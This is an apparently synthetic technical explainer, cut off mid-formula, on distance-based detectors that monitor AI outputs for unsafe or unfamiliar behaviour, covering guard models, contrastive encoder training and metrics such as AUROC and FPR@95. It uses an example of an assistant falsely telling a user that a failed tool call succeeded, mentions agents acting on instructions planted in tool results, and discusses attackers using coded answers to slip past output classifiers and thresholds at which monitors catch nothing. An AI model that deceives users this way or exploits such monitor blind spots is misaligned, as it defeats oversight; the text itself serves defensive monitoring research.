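# Learned similarity measures for detecting unsafe or unfamiliar AI outputs

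## What these detectors measure and how they are judged

A similarity-based detector monitors an AI system by turning its outputs or activations (the numbers a model computes at a given layer as it processes text) into vectors and measuring how far they lie from the vectors of stored examples of known behaviour. Researchers propose such detectors mainly as a companion to guard models, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. A guard model can fail on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data, and a large distance from that data is one way to detect that a conversation is unfamiliar.

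*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical failure in its benchmark. A user asks an assistant to create a gym playlist with three songs. The assistant calls its playlist function, which returns an error, but then congratulates the user on the new playlist. In the safety training data, function calls always succeed and are labeled "safe", so a guard model can learn that function calls are harmless and let the false reply through. The error makes the conversation unusual, which gives a detector that measures distance from the training data a chance of reacting to it, though a small one in practice. When Feng and colleagues added a distance score to their guard model, the combination caught 2.7% of conversations of this type, compared with 0.6% for the guard model alone, with the threshold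 set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations raised an alarm.

### The parts of a detector

An encoder first turns text, an image or a record of actions into a vector called an embedding. The encoder is itself a network. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) pass each text through three ready-made sentence encoders. Feng and colleagues instead use the guard model's own activations at the last token of the conversation. The choice of encoder and its training limit what a detector can distinguish, because no distance formula can separate a truthful confirmation from a false one if their embeddings are nearly the same.

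The detector compares the embedding with a reference set of stored examples of known behaviour. Ganguly and colleagues use about 40,000 safe examples from three public collections of instructions and chats. A one-reference detector holds only safe examples and flags whatever is far from them. A two-reference detector also holds unsafe examples and compares the embedding's distances to the two sets. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same kind of source as the reference set and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise, whether or not they are harmful.

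A distance function d then reduces the comparison to one number, the score s(x) = d(f(x), R), where x is the output, f is the encoder and R is the reference set. The function might measure the distance to the k-th closest stored example, or to the mean of all stored examples, adjusted for how much they vary in each direction.

The detector flags x when its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Feng and colleagues choose t so that a fixed share of safe, in-distribution conversations, 1% in their main results, scores above it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies a standard bound on the data needed to set t. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate stays within a budget α, a developer needs at least log(0.05) / log(1 − α) independent safe cases. That makes 59 cases for a 5% budget, and the same formula gives 299 for 1%. These cases must also resemble the ones the detector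 will be used on.

When the score crosses the threshold, the system may block the reply or send the conversation to the developer for review. A developer who only queues conversations for review can set a lower threshold than one who cuts users off, as long as the reviewers have time to keep up.

### From face verification to novelty detection

The idea is older than language models. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the interest in anomalies to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the rest. They note that applying this definition requires a way to measure deviation and a threshold for "markedly". Metric learning can supply the measure by training a network so that the distance between two embeddings reflects how alike the inputs are. In 2005 Sumit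 Chopra, Raia Hadsell and Yann LeCun did this for face verification, using two copies of one network to embed two photographs so that a short distance indicates the same person. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, applied the method to detecting inputs from unknown classes. They argued that an ordinary classifier gives even an image of something new a confident label because its class probabilities must sum to one. They trained an embedding on known traffic signs and tested it on signs of other classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known signs, 5.2% of unknown signs also passed, against 8.7% for ODIN, which relies on the classifier's confidence. The advantage disappeared when they split the classes at random, so that a left-turn sign could be known and its mirror image unknown. About 21% of unknown signs then passed under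 either method.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe

A traffic-sign reader needs to detect unknown signs, whereas a safety monitor needs to detect unsafe outputs, for which distance is only an imperfect proxy. An output can be unfamiliar, unsafe, both, or neither.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A pasta recipe in English | A fluent medical answer that gives ten times the correct dose |
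| **Unfamiliar** | A knock-knock joke in Swahili, where the reference set is in English | A claim that a failed tool call succeeded |

A one-reference detector flags the bottom row and passes the top row, so it raises a false alarm on the joke and misses the overdose. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, their guard model flagged none of them on its own but 98.4% when combined with a distance score. They argue that some false alarms are acceptable because developers can later add harmless novelties to the reference data, and because catching a catastrophic failure may be worth the extra alarms.

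Ganguly and colleagues go further, arguing that adversarial prompts must depart from the statistical patterns of normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a good description of typical safe use is enough to detect them. This is plausible for many jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse), which often rely on ciphers or elaborate role play. It is much less plausible for outputs, since harmful ones such as the overdose in the table need no unusual wording. Their formal set-up also mixes unsafe text with text that is only unfamiliar, because the distribution it labels harmful includes off-topic queries along with attacks and toxic text.

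Treating a large distance as evidence of danger takes two inferences, that a distant input is unfamiliar and that an unfamiliar input is unsafe, and either can be wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute the first in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that detectors built on the features of supervised models wrongly equate a large distance in feature space with being out-of-distribution. A network trained for one task can discard differences that are irrelevant to that task, and may therefore place an unfamiliar input close to familiar ones.

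### Prompt, response or whole conversation

A detector can score the user's prompt, the model's response, or both along with everything that came before them. In the playlist case, the prompt is an ordinary request, and the response, read alone, is an ordinary cheerful confirmation. The deception is visible only when the scored text includes the error message.

Prompt scoring is fast because it can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it measures what the user asked for, and a model may answer a dangerous prompt with a safe refusal. Feng and colleagues give this as one reason for training a single guard model on complete conversations. Response scoring can miss harmful answers written in coded language, metaphors or substituted words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes attackers who get a model to answer this way, which can evade a classifier that reads only the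 output. Its system uses an "exchange classifier", which judges each piece of output in the context of its input. This is a guard model that doesn't measure distance, but coded answers pose the same problem for a distance detector that embeds responses in isolation.

Scoring the whole conversation can weaken the signal. One score Feng and colleagues tested was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged over all tokens. It worked well on gushing flattery, where many words are unusual, but badly on the tool-call deceptions, where a few odd tokens barely changed the average.

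The unit also affects the number of alarms. Suppose a safe attempt at a task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an agent makes ten attempts. Gao calculates that if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A false-alarm rate per message is therefore a poor guide to how often a whole task will be interrupted.

### Recall, false positive rate, AUROC and FPR@95

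Ten outputs with invented distances are enough to show how the usual measures work. Four of the outputs are unsafe.

| Output | Truth | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Joke in Swahili | safe | 9.1 |
| Claim that a failed tool call succeeded | unsafe | 7.4 |
| Break-in instructions written as a film script | unsafe | 6.8 |
| Undisclosed email of user data to a stranger | unsafe | 6.0 |
| Explanation of a rare tax form | safe | 4.2 |
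| Medical answer with a tenfold dose | unsafe | 3.5 |
| Pasta recipe | safe | 3.1 |
| Travel plan | safe | 2.7 |
| Summary of a news story | safe | 2.2 |
| Thank-you letter | safe | 1.8 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags. At a threshold of 5.0, it flags three of the four unsafe cases, so recall is 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe cases that it flags, here one of six, or 17%. Recall and FPR at a given threshold together form what *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls the detector's operating point.

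AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the chance that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table's 4 unsafe and 6 safe outputs form 24 pairs. The three highest-scoring unsafe outputs each score above five safe ones, and the medical answer scores above four. The unsafe output therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

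FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 95% of unsafe outputs. With only four unsafe outputs, the detector must catch all four, which requires a threshold just below 3.5. The joke and the tax form are then false alarms, so FPR@95 is 2/6, or 33%.

Readers who compare published values of FPR@95 need to check which class the researchers treat as positive. Ganguly and colleagues use the measure as defined here, with harmful text as the class to catch. Salehi and colleagues note that work on OOD detection usually treats in-distribution data as positive, as Masana and colleagues do. Under that convention, the threshold must let 95% of the familiar data pass, and the measure is the share of unfamiliar data that also passes. If the six safe outputs in the table count as familiar data, all six must pass, which raises the threshold to 9.1. All four unsafe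 outputs then pass too, so FPR@95 is 100%, compared with 33% for the same scores under the first convention. AUROC does not change if the direction of the score is reversed along with the classes.

Scores also depend on which cases count as positives. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, groups unsafe, anomalous and OOD cases together as positives, so a detector may score well in such a test by detecting only novelty. Ganguly and colleagues' best result was an FPR@95 of 2.0% on a set of offensive texts, where the best competing method had 75.2%. But the harmful texts came from one collection and the safe ones from others, so part of a detector's score could come from telling the collections apart.

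### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

Of the ten outputs in the table, the joke in Swahili has the highest score. A developer who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe outputs would have to set the threshold at 9.1 or higher. Recall would then fall from 75% to zero, though the AUROC would still be 0.79.

More data does not fix this. Suppose a test set has 1,000 safe outputs, and 20 of them, in rare languages or odd formats, score above every unsafe output while the other 980 score below every unsafe output. An unsafe output then scores higher than a safe one 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. The FPR@95 is only 2%. But at a 1% false positive rate, the detector can flag at most ten safe outputs, so the threshold must sit among those 20, above every unsafe output, and the detector catches nothing. AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe outputs, so the few safe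 outputs with extreme scores barely change it, even though they determine where a strict threshold must go.

In Gao's experiments, monitors with a high AUROC missed many unsafe cases when few false alarms were allowed. He tested monitors that read an AI agent's activations just after it received a tool result with a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry the instruction out. These were probes, small classifiers trained on activations, rather than distance detectors, but thresholds work the same way for both. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC was measured over runs and the recall over cases, which each grouped up to ten runs. The 38 cases also fell just short of the minimum of 40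 that Gao had set. His test on single high-stakes inputs allows a cleaner comparison. There, a monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.96 and a recall of 64% at the 5% setting, which makes it useful but far weaker than its AUROC suggests. In an exploratory test, he retrained a monitor to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, while its recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%.

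AUROC also does not account for how rare unsafe cases are. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on the prediction of violent crime, gives the example of a tool with an AUROC of 0.70. About 70% of its flags are correct when half of the people assessed go on to offend, but only about 10% are correct when 3% do. Unsafe outputs from a deployed assistant may be even rarer. If one output in a thousand is unsafe, a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate will flag about 1,049 of every 100,000 outputs, and only 50 of those will be unsafe.

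## Training an encoder to place similar outputs together

The distances used in all these measures depend on how the encoder was trained. Developers usually train it with a contrastive objective, a loss that pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. They have to decide which examples match, and matching the same texts differently produces a different measure of distance.

### Pairs and triplets

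The pairwise contrastive loss compares two examples at a time. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, give each pair a label Y, which is 0 if the two examples are similar and 1 if they are not. With D as the distance between the two embeddings and m as a chosen margin, the loss is

L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

For a similar pair, only the first term remains, and it falls to zero when the two embeddings coincide. For a dissimilar pair, only the second term remains, and it is zero once the embeddings are at least m apart. Hadsell and colleagues compare the effect to a system of springs, in which similar points are joined by springs that always pull them together, and dissimilar points by springs that push them apart until the distance reaches m.

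Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, object that the pairwise loss drives all photographs of one person towards a single point. They use the triplet loss, which only requires that photographs of one person lie closer to each other than to anyone else's. It compares an anchor a with a positive p, which matches it, and a negative n, which does not:

L = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

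They did not test the two losses against each other, so their case for the triplet loss rests on this argument and on the accuracy of their own system.

Suppose the anchor is an assistant's honest report that a tool call failed, the positive is another honest report of a failure, and the negative is a false claim that the call succeeded. Let d(a,p) be 0.4, d(a,n) be 0.7 and the margin be 0.5. The negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but only by 0.3, which is less than the margin. The loss is therefore 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2.

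Training lowers this loss by moving the anchor and the positive towards each other, and the anchor and the negative away from each other. The table shows two steps of size 0.02 for three points on a line. The anchor moves twice as far as either of the other points because both distance terms in the loss move it in the same direction.

| | Positive | Anchor | Negative | d(a,p) | d(a,n) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
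| Start | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| After step 1 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.72 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| After step 2 | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.74 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0 |

Once the negative is at least 0.5 farther from the anchor than the positive is, the loss is zero and this triplet has no effect on training. In a real network, each step changes the weights instead of moving the points directly, so it also shifts the embeddings of every other text.

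The triplet loss constrains only the difference between two distances, so a detector that uses a single threshold can fail even when the loss is zero. For example, a triplet with distances of 0.1 and 0.6 and another with distances of 1.1 and 1.6 both have zero loss, but no single threshold can classify both correctly because the mismatch in the first (0.6) is closer than the match in the second (1.1). The problem may be mild in practice, since Schroff and colleagues reached 99.63% accuracy on a standard face verification test using one threshold on squared distance for all pairs. The pairwise loss avoids the problem in principle because it sets absolute distance targets of 0 for matches and at least m for mismatches.

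### Comparing one example with a whole batch

InfoNCE, the third loss, compares the anchor with one positive and many negatives at once:

L = −log [ exp(s(a,p)/τ) / ( exp(s(a,p)/τ) + Σₖ exp(s(a,nₖ)/τ) ) ]

Here s is a similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates, so the loss is small when the positive is much more similar to the anchor than any negative is. Unlike the triplet loss, InfoNCE never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing every negative away from the anchor at least slightly. The negatives are usually the other examples in the same training batch, so the developer doesn't have to collect them separately.

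A lower temperature concentrates the push away from the anchor on the nearest negatives. Suppose the anchor's similarity is 0.8 to the positive, 0.6 to one negative and 0.1 to another. At a temperature of 0.5, 73% of the push falls on the nearer negative. At 0.1, over 99% does. The loss for the same three similarities also drops, from 0.65 to 0.13, which leaves less to improve. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, argue that the encoder learns poorer features when the loss becomes this small so early. They trained encoders on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and used them to detect images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes. The AUROC was 0.667 at a temperature of 0.001, 0.855 at 0.1 and 0.895 at 0.5. But the best temperature depends on how varied the familiar data are. When all the familiar images belonged to a single class, Sehwag and colleagues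 lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 because they no longer wanted training to spread those images so far apart.

InfoNCE needs no labels if the positive is an altered copy of the anchor. Where labels exist, the supervised contrastive loss treats every example in the batch with the anchor's label as a positive. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* gives it in the following form, to which the temperature is added here:

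L = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(s(a,p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(a,j)/τ) ]

P is the set of examples that share the anchor's label, and j runs over everything in the batch except the anchor. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) presents this loss as an extension of InfoNCE to labelled data. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which introduced the loss, treats the triplet loss as the special case with one positive and one negative. It also reports that, with the same network and batch size, the supervised contrastive loss led to 78.7% accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs, compared with 57.4% for N-pairs, an older loss without a temperature. This improvement in classification may not carry over to detecting novelty.

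When an example has many positives, the loss pulls it towards the average of its class instead of towards one partner. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) notes that this helps examples of a class to cluster when the labels are reliable and the examples are equally informative. Safety datasets often meet neither condition, because annotators disagree about borderline answers and a blatant threat is a more informative example of unsafe output than a subtly wrong dose.

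### Unit length, collapse and hard negatives

Developers usually divide each embedding by its length, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. The squared distance between two of them is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order. Normalisation also prevents the network from reducing the loss just by lengthening the embeddings. If it doubled the length of every embedding in the triplet above, the distances would become 0.8 and 1.4 and the loss would be zero, but the encoder would be no better at separating honest reports from false ones.

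Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that contrastive training tends to give familiar images longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones. Their detector multiplies an embedding's length by its cosine similarity to the nearest training image. A detector that first normalises all embeddings to the same length can't use this difference.

Another failure is collapse, in which the encoder maps every input to the same point. All distances are then zero, so a detector can do no better than guess. Hadsell and colleagues point out that training on similar pairs alone usually leads to collapse, because a constant output makes every such pair a perfect match. Negatives penalize collapse. A collapsed network has a triplet loss equal to the margin, 0.5 in the example, and an InfoNCE loss of log(K + 1) with K negatives. Training can still get stuck in a collapsed state if the negatives are badly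 chosen.

Choosing negatives is difficult because most random ones don't improve the encoder. A pasta recipe is already far from a report of a failed tool call, so that triplet has zero loss. Useful training requires hard negatives, which should be far from the anchor but are easily mistaken for a match. Schroff and colleagues searched for them inside each batch of about 1,800 faces. Picking the hardest ones early in training could collapse the network, and mislabelled or blurry photographs would dominate the selection. The researchers therefore preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther from the anchor than the positive does but still within the margin. The false claim in the worked example is semi-hard because its distance of 0.7 falls between 0.4 and 0.9.

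In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) define hard negatives as harmful representations that closely resemble benign ones. They generate these with a small attack network and apply a triplet loss to the language model itself, as a defence rather than a detector. A developer training an encoder on text could write hard negatives by hand. For example, a medical answer that recommends 50 mg is a hard negative for one that correctly recommends 5 mg, and an encoder trained without such pairs may not preserve the difference.

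### How the choice of pairs defines "similar"

Hadsell and colleagues showed how the choice of pairs affects the encoder, using images of handwritten 4s and 9s and copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. In one run, they matched each image with its five nearest neighbours by pixel distance. Shifting a digit changes many pixels, so the encoder sorted the images into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. In another run, they used the same images but added the shifted copies of each digit and of its neighbours to the matches. The new encoder ignored position and placed shifted copies of a digit close together.

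The same happens with text. The four outputs below are invented, and each shares exactly one property with each of the others.

| Output | Topic | Author | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on storing bleach | chemicals | A | safe |
| Instructions for making toxic gas from bleach | chemicals | B | unsafe |
| Phishing email from a fake bank | money | A | unsafe |
| Monthly budget for a family | money | B | safe |

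Matching by topic trains the encoder to put the toxic-gas instructions next to the storage advice. Matching by author puts them next to the family budget, and matching by safety label puts them next to the phishing email. Suppose a one-reference detector stores the two safe outputs. With the topic or author encoder, both unsafe outputs pass because each lies close to a safe output with the same topic or writing style. Only the encoder trained on safety labels places both of them far from the reference set. The author encoder would still be useful for other purposes, such as detecting replies that the usual model didn't write.

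### Contrastive training for unfamiliar images

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers adapted these losses to OOD detection in images. They scored photographs for novelty, with no notion of harm.

CSI, the method Tack and colleagues developed, builds on SimCLR, which applies InfoNCE to unlabelled images. SimCLR's positives are two random edits of one photograph, such as a crop and a colour change, and its negatives are the other photographs in the batch. CSI adds copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as further negatives and trains a small classifier to predict the rotation. The rotated copies stand in for novel images because they resemble the training data without belonging to it.

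They tested CSI by taking each class of CIFAR-10 in turn as the familiar one and the other nine as novel. CSI, which treats rotated copies as negatives, had an average AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method and 0.879 for plain SimCLR. When they used rotated copies as positives instead, the AUROC fell to 0.765. The best choice of transformation also depends on the data. Rotating a photograph of a surface texture hardly changes it, and on textures CSI did worse than plain SimCLR when it used rotation but better when it used random noise.

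In a standard test that trains a simple classifier on the embeddings, CSI classified CIFAR-10 images about as accurately as SimCLR (90.2% against 90.5%), so classification accuracy did not reveal CSI's advantage in detecting novelty. The researchers also found that two popular sets of novel test images contained artefacts from faulty resizing. On corrected versions of the sets, CSI's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903 on one and from 0.976 to 0.933 on the other, so part of the original score had come from detecting the resizing.

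Sehwag and colleagues kept the unlabelled training but left out the rotations. Their method, SSD, scores images by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the familiar data, adjusted for the data's spread. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, SSD detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.996. PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, scored 0.158 on the same task because it usually assigned higher probabilities to house numbers than to the kind of images it was trained on.

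SSD's results varied widely with the task. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, its AUROC was only 0.696, though a network trained on class labels in the ordinary way scored 0.553. Giving SSD five examples from each novel class raised its AUROC to 0.783. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, SSD scored 0.452, which is worse than guessing, while the network trained on labels scored 0.755. A variant called SSD+ uses labels through the supervised contrastive loss.

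Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argued that this loss leaves the known classes too close together. Novel images, in their account, tend to fall between the clusters of known classes. A fox, for example, lands between cats and dogs, and is easier to detect if those two clusters are far apart. Their method, CIDER, keeps a running average of each class's embeddings, called its prototype. One part of the loss pulls every image towards its own prototype, and a second part pushes the C prototypes away from each other:

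L = (1/C) Σᵢ log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(μᵢ·μⱼ/τ) ]

Here μᵢ is the prototype of class i. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between prototypes was 75.5 degrees with the supervised contrastive loss and 87.5 degrees with CIDER.

The next table gives their comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and results averaged over five sets of novel images. The third column is FPR@95 with familiar images as the positive class. KNN+ combines the supervised contrastive loss with nearest-neighbour distance, the distance to the k-th closest stored example.

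| Method | Distance or score | Novel images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Similarity and length, with rotations | 67.5% | 0.848 |
| SSD+ | Mahalanobis | 67.2% | 0.859 |
| KNN+ | Nearest neighbour | 60.2% | 0.861 |
| CIDER | Nearest neighbour | 46.9% | 0.877 |

CIDER still accepted almost half of the novel images, and its advantage over other methods varied by dataset. It accepted 16.2% of the images in LSUN, a set of scenes, compared with 49.0% for KNN+. On Places365, another set of scenes, it accepted 79.6%, and its AUROC was 0.734, lower than SSD+'s 0.799. Ming and colleagues also trained with each part of the loss alone. Without the term that pushes prototypes apart, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.857, while accuracy on the known classes stayed at about 75%. With only that term, the AUROC was 0.541 and the accuracy 2%, because nothing in the loss pulled images toward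 their prototypes.

Recent detectors for language models use large pretrained networks instead of this kind of specialised training. Ganguly and colleagues use sentence encoders, and Feng and colleagues read the activations of a guard model. These networks were all trained for other purposes, and neither team trains a new encoder on its reference set. Ming and colleagues had already reduced this training in their larger test on 100 ImageNet classes, where they took a pretrained network and adjusted only its last block and a small added layer for ten epochs.

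### How developers train current text encoders

In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a typical way to build a modern text encoder. They start from Qwen3, a family of language models, and use the last layer's activations at an end-of-text marker as the embedding. The three encoders have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and produce embeddings of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers.

Training has two stages. The first uses about 150 million pairs of related texts generated by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To make a search pair, the model received a passage and a few candidate personas, chose a persona, a question type and a difficulty, and wrote a query that the passage could answer. The second stage uses about 7 million labelled pairs from public collections and 12 million of the synthetic pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Finally, Zhang and colleagues merge several saved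 versions of the network into one. On MMTEB, a multilingual benchmark that covers search, classification and other tasks, the smallest encoder scored 64.3, compared with 61.2 without the synthetic data and 62.6 without merging.

Both stages use a version of the InfoNCE loss. For each query, the positive is the matching document. The negatives include the other queries and documents in the batch, and hard negatives supplied with the query. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they found the hard negatives.

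Some negatives are actually matches that nobody labelled, and pushing them away would teach the encoder to separate texts that belong together. The loss therefore ignores any negative whose similarity to the query exceeds that of the labelled match by more than 0.1. If the labelled match has a similarity of 0.70, for example, the loss ignores a negative at 0.85. This is sensible for search but could backfire if a developer reused the recipe with safety labels. If the encoder rated an unsafe output as well above a true match in similarity to a safe anchor, the rule would discard that output as a probable labelling error, even though this is the kind of mistake that training most needs to correct.

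This recipe mostly trains the encoder to treat relevance as similarity. A passage that answers a question counts as a match whether or not its answer is safe to follow, so the encoder may place the correct dose and the tenfold dose close to the question and to each other. The labelled data do include natural language inference (NLI) datasets, which mark whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. These may help the encoder separate similarly worded sentences with opposite meanings. Users can also add an instruction to the query that describes the kind of similarity they want. But only the query gets an instruction, so a monitor that treats a new output as the query would still compare it with reference embeddings made without one.

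A monitor for a system that produces images needs an encoder that accepts images. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) extends the approach to images. Its 8-billion-parameter encoder does slightly worse on text than the text-only encoder of the same size, scoring 67.9 on MMTEB against 70.6. Neither score measures how well distances separate safe outputs from unsafe ones.

### General-purpose encoders and safety labels

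A developer can use such an encoder as it is or train one on safety labels. A general-purpose encoder captures much of what distinguishes ordinary texts, including topic and often language and style, so it is sensitive to many kinds of novelty, including harmless ones such as the joke in Swahili. But a small change that makes an answer dangerous may barely move its embedding.

Training on safety labels reverses these priorities. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes the supervised contrastive loss as making embeddings invariant within a class while preserving the features needed to tell classes apart. If the only classes are "safe" and "unsafe", the loss trains the encoder to place a recipe, a travel plan and a joke at the same point. The detector should then flag fewer outputs that are new but harmless. But a new kind of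 harm may share none of the features that marked unsafe outputs in training, so its embedding can fall among the safe ones, even though a detector using the general-purpose encoder might have flagged it as unfamiliar.

The image experiments support part of this reasoning. SSD's encoder, trained without labels, beat the network trained on class labels when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 was the novel data. This may be because training on labels discarded features that distinguished the novel images. The result was reversed on ImageNet-O, so training without labels is not always better. Both experiments used at least a hundred classes, whereas a safety label has only two, so training on it does even less to preserve detail.

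Finer labels would reduce the problem. A developer could label the type of harm and the type of safe task, so that phishing emails and dangerous doses form separate clusters and the encoder has to keep the features that distinguish them. The developer could also leave the general-purpose encoder unchanged and train only a small projection of its embeddings on safe and unsafe prompts.

With either approach, the labels can also teach the encoder the wrong distinction. If all the unsafe examples come from one collection and all the safe ones from another, matching by safety label is the same as matching by source. The encoder can then reach a low loss by learning each collection's format or writing style, and the detector would miss a harmful answer written in the style of the safe collection.

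## Turning an embedding into a distance from reference outputs

A developer with a trained encoder still has to decide what to embed and how to measure the embedding's distance from the reference set. Either decision can change which of two outputs looks less familiar.

### Finished text or the model's own activations

One option is to pass the finished text through a separate encoder, as Ganguly and colleagues do. This works for any system whose text the developer can read, including a model available only through an API. The stored embeddings also remain usable if the developer replaces the model that writes the text. But the detector has to run a second network on every output, and it can use only the information in the text.

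The other option is to reuse the activations that the generating model computes while it writes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) does this for summarisation and translation models, and reports that the extra computation is negligible. The activations at each token also depend on everything before it, so a cheerful confirmation produces different activations after an error message than after a successful tool call. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals and must recompute the reference set for every new version, because the same position in the vector may carry different information in each version.

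A developer who has stored only the text can still recover the activations by running the model over the old prompt and response. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran models this way to recover token probabilities for responses that human annotators had already checked for hallucinations (claims that the supplied text does not support).

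### Which layer and which tokens

A 12-layer model that writes a 200-token reply computes 2,400 activation vectors, which the detector must reduce to one. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the entire text, which is a reason to use only those. An average over all tokens draws on the whole reply, but a few odd tokens barely change it, just as they barely change perplexity.

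In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) compared several embeddings from a 12-layer network trained to classify the sentiment of short reviews. They treated newsgroup posts as unfamiliar inputs and scored them by Mahalanobis distance. Such classifiers usually use the last layer's vector for a marker at the start of the text as the embedding.

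| Tokens | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Last | 0.905 |
| Average of all | Last | 0.932 |
| Start marker | All | 0.943 |
| Average of all | First and last | 0.987 |
| Average of all | All | 0.9999 |

Their explanation is that training for sentiment adapts the last layer to that task, while earlier layers keep more general information about the text. The improvement was mostly in detecting changes of style and length. With longer film reviews as the unfamiliar data, averaging over all tokens and layers raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.976. With news on new topics in a familiar style, it rose only from 0.834 to 0.838. A harmful answer in an assistant's usual style is more like the news on new topics, so averaging may help a safety monitor less than the table suggests. The tests also scored a classifier's inputs rather than text generated by a model.

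Sensitivity to length can also inflate test results. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, adapted a published score to separate spam from ordinary text messages. The score's AUROC was 0.919 on the raw data but 0.530 when each range of lengths contained equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages.

A developer with unsafe examples can test which layers best separate them from safe ones, for instance with matched pairs of prompts. *TrajGuard* (2026) selects eight layers using jailbreaks that share no prompts or templates with its test set. A one-reference detector has no unsafe examples, so averaging over every layer is a sensible default. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best subset of layers had an AUROC only 0.3 percentage points higher than using all of them, even though they found that subset by searching on the test data.

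### Four ways to measure distance

Let z be the embedding of a new output and μ the mean, or centroid, of the reference embeddings. The simplest measure is the cosine distance to the centroid:

d(z) = 1 − (z · μ) / (|z| |μ|)

The detector computes the cosine distance between the output's embedding and a single stored reference vector by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths and subtracting the result from 1. This measure assumes that the embeddings of familiar outputs all point in roughly the same direction and vary equally on every side of it. A small deviation of a kind that never occurs in the reference set therefore counts the same as a common one of equal size.

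**Mahalanobis distance** corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the reference embeddings vary in each direction and which positions vary together:

D(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

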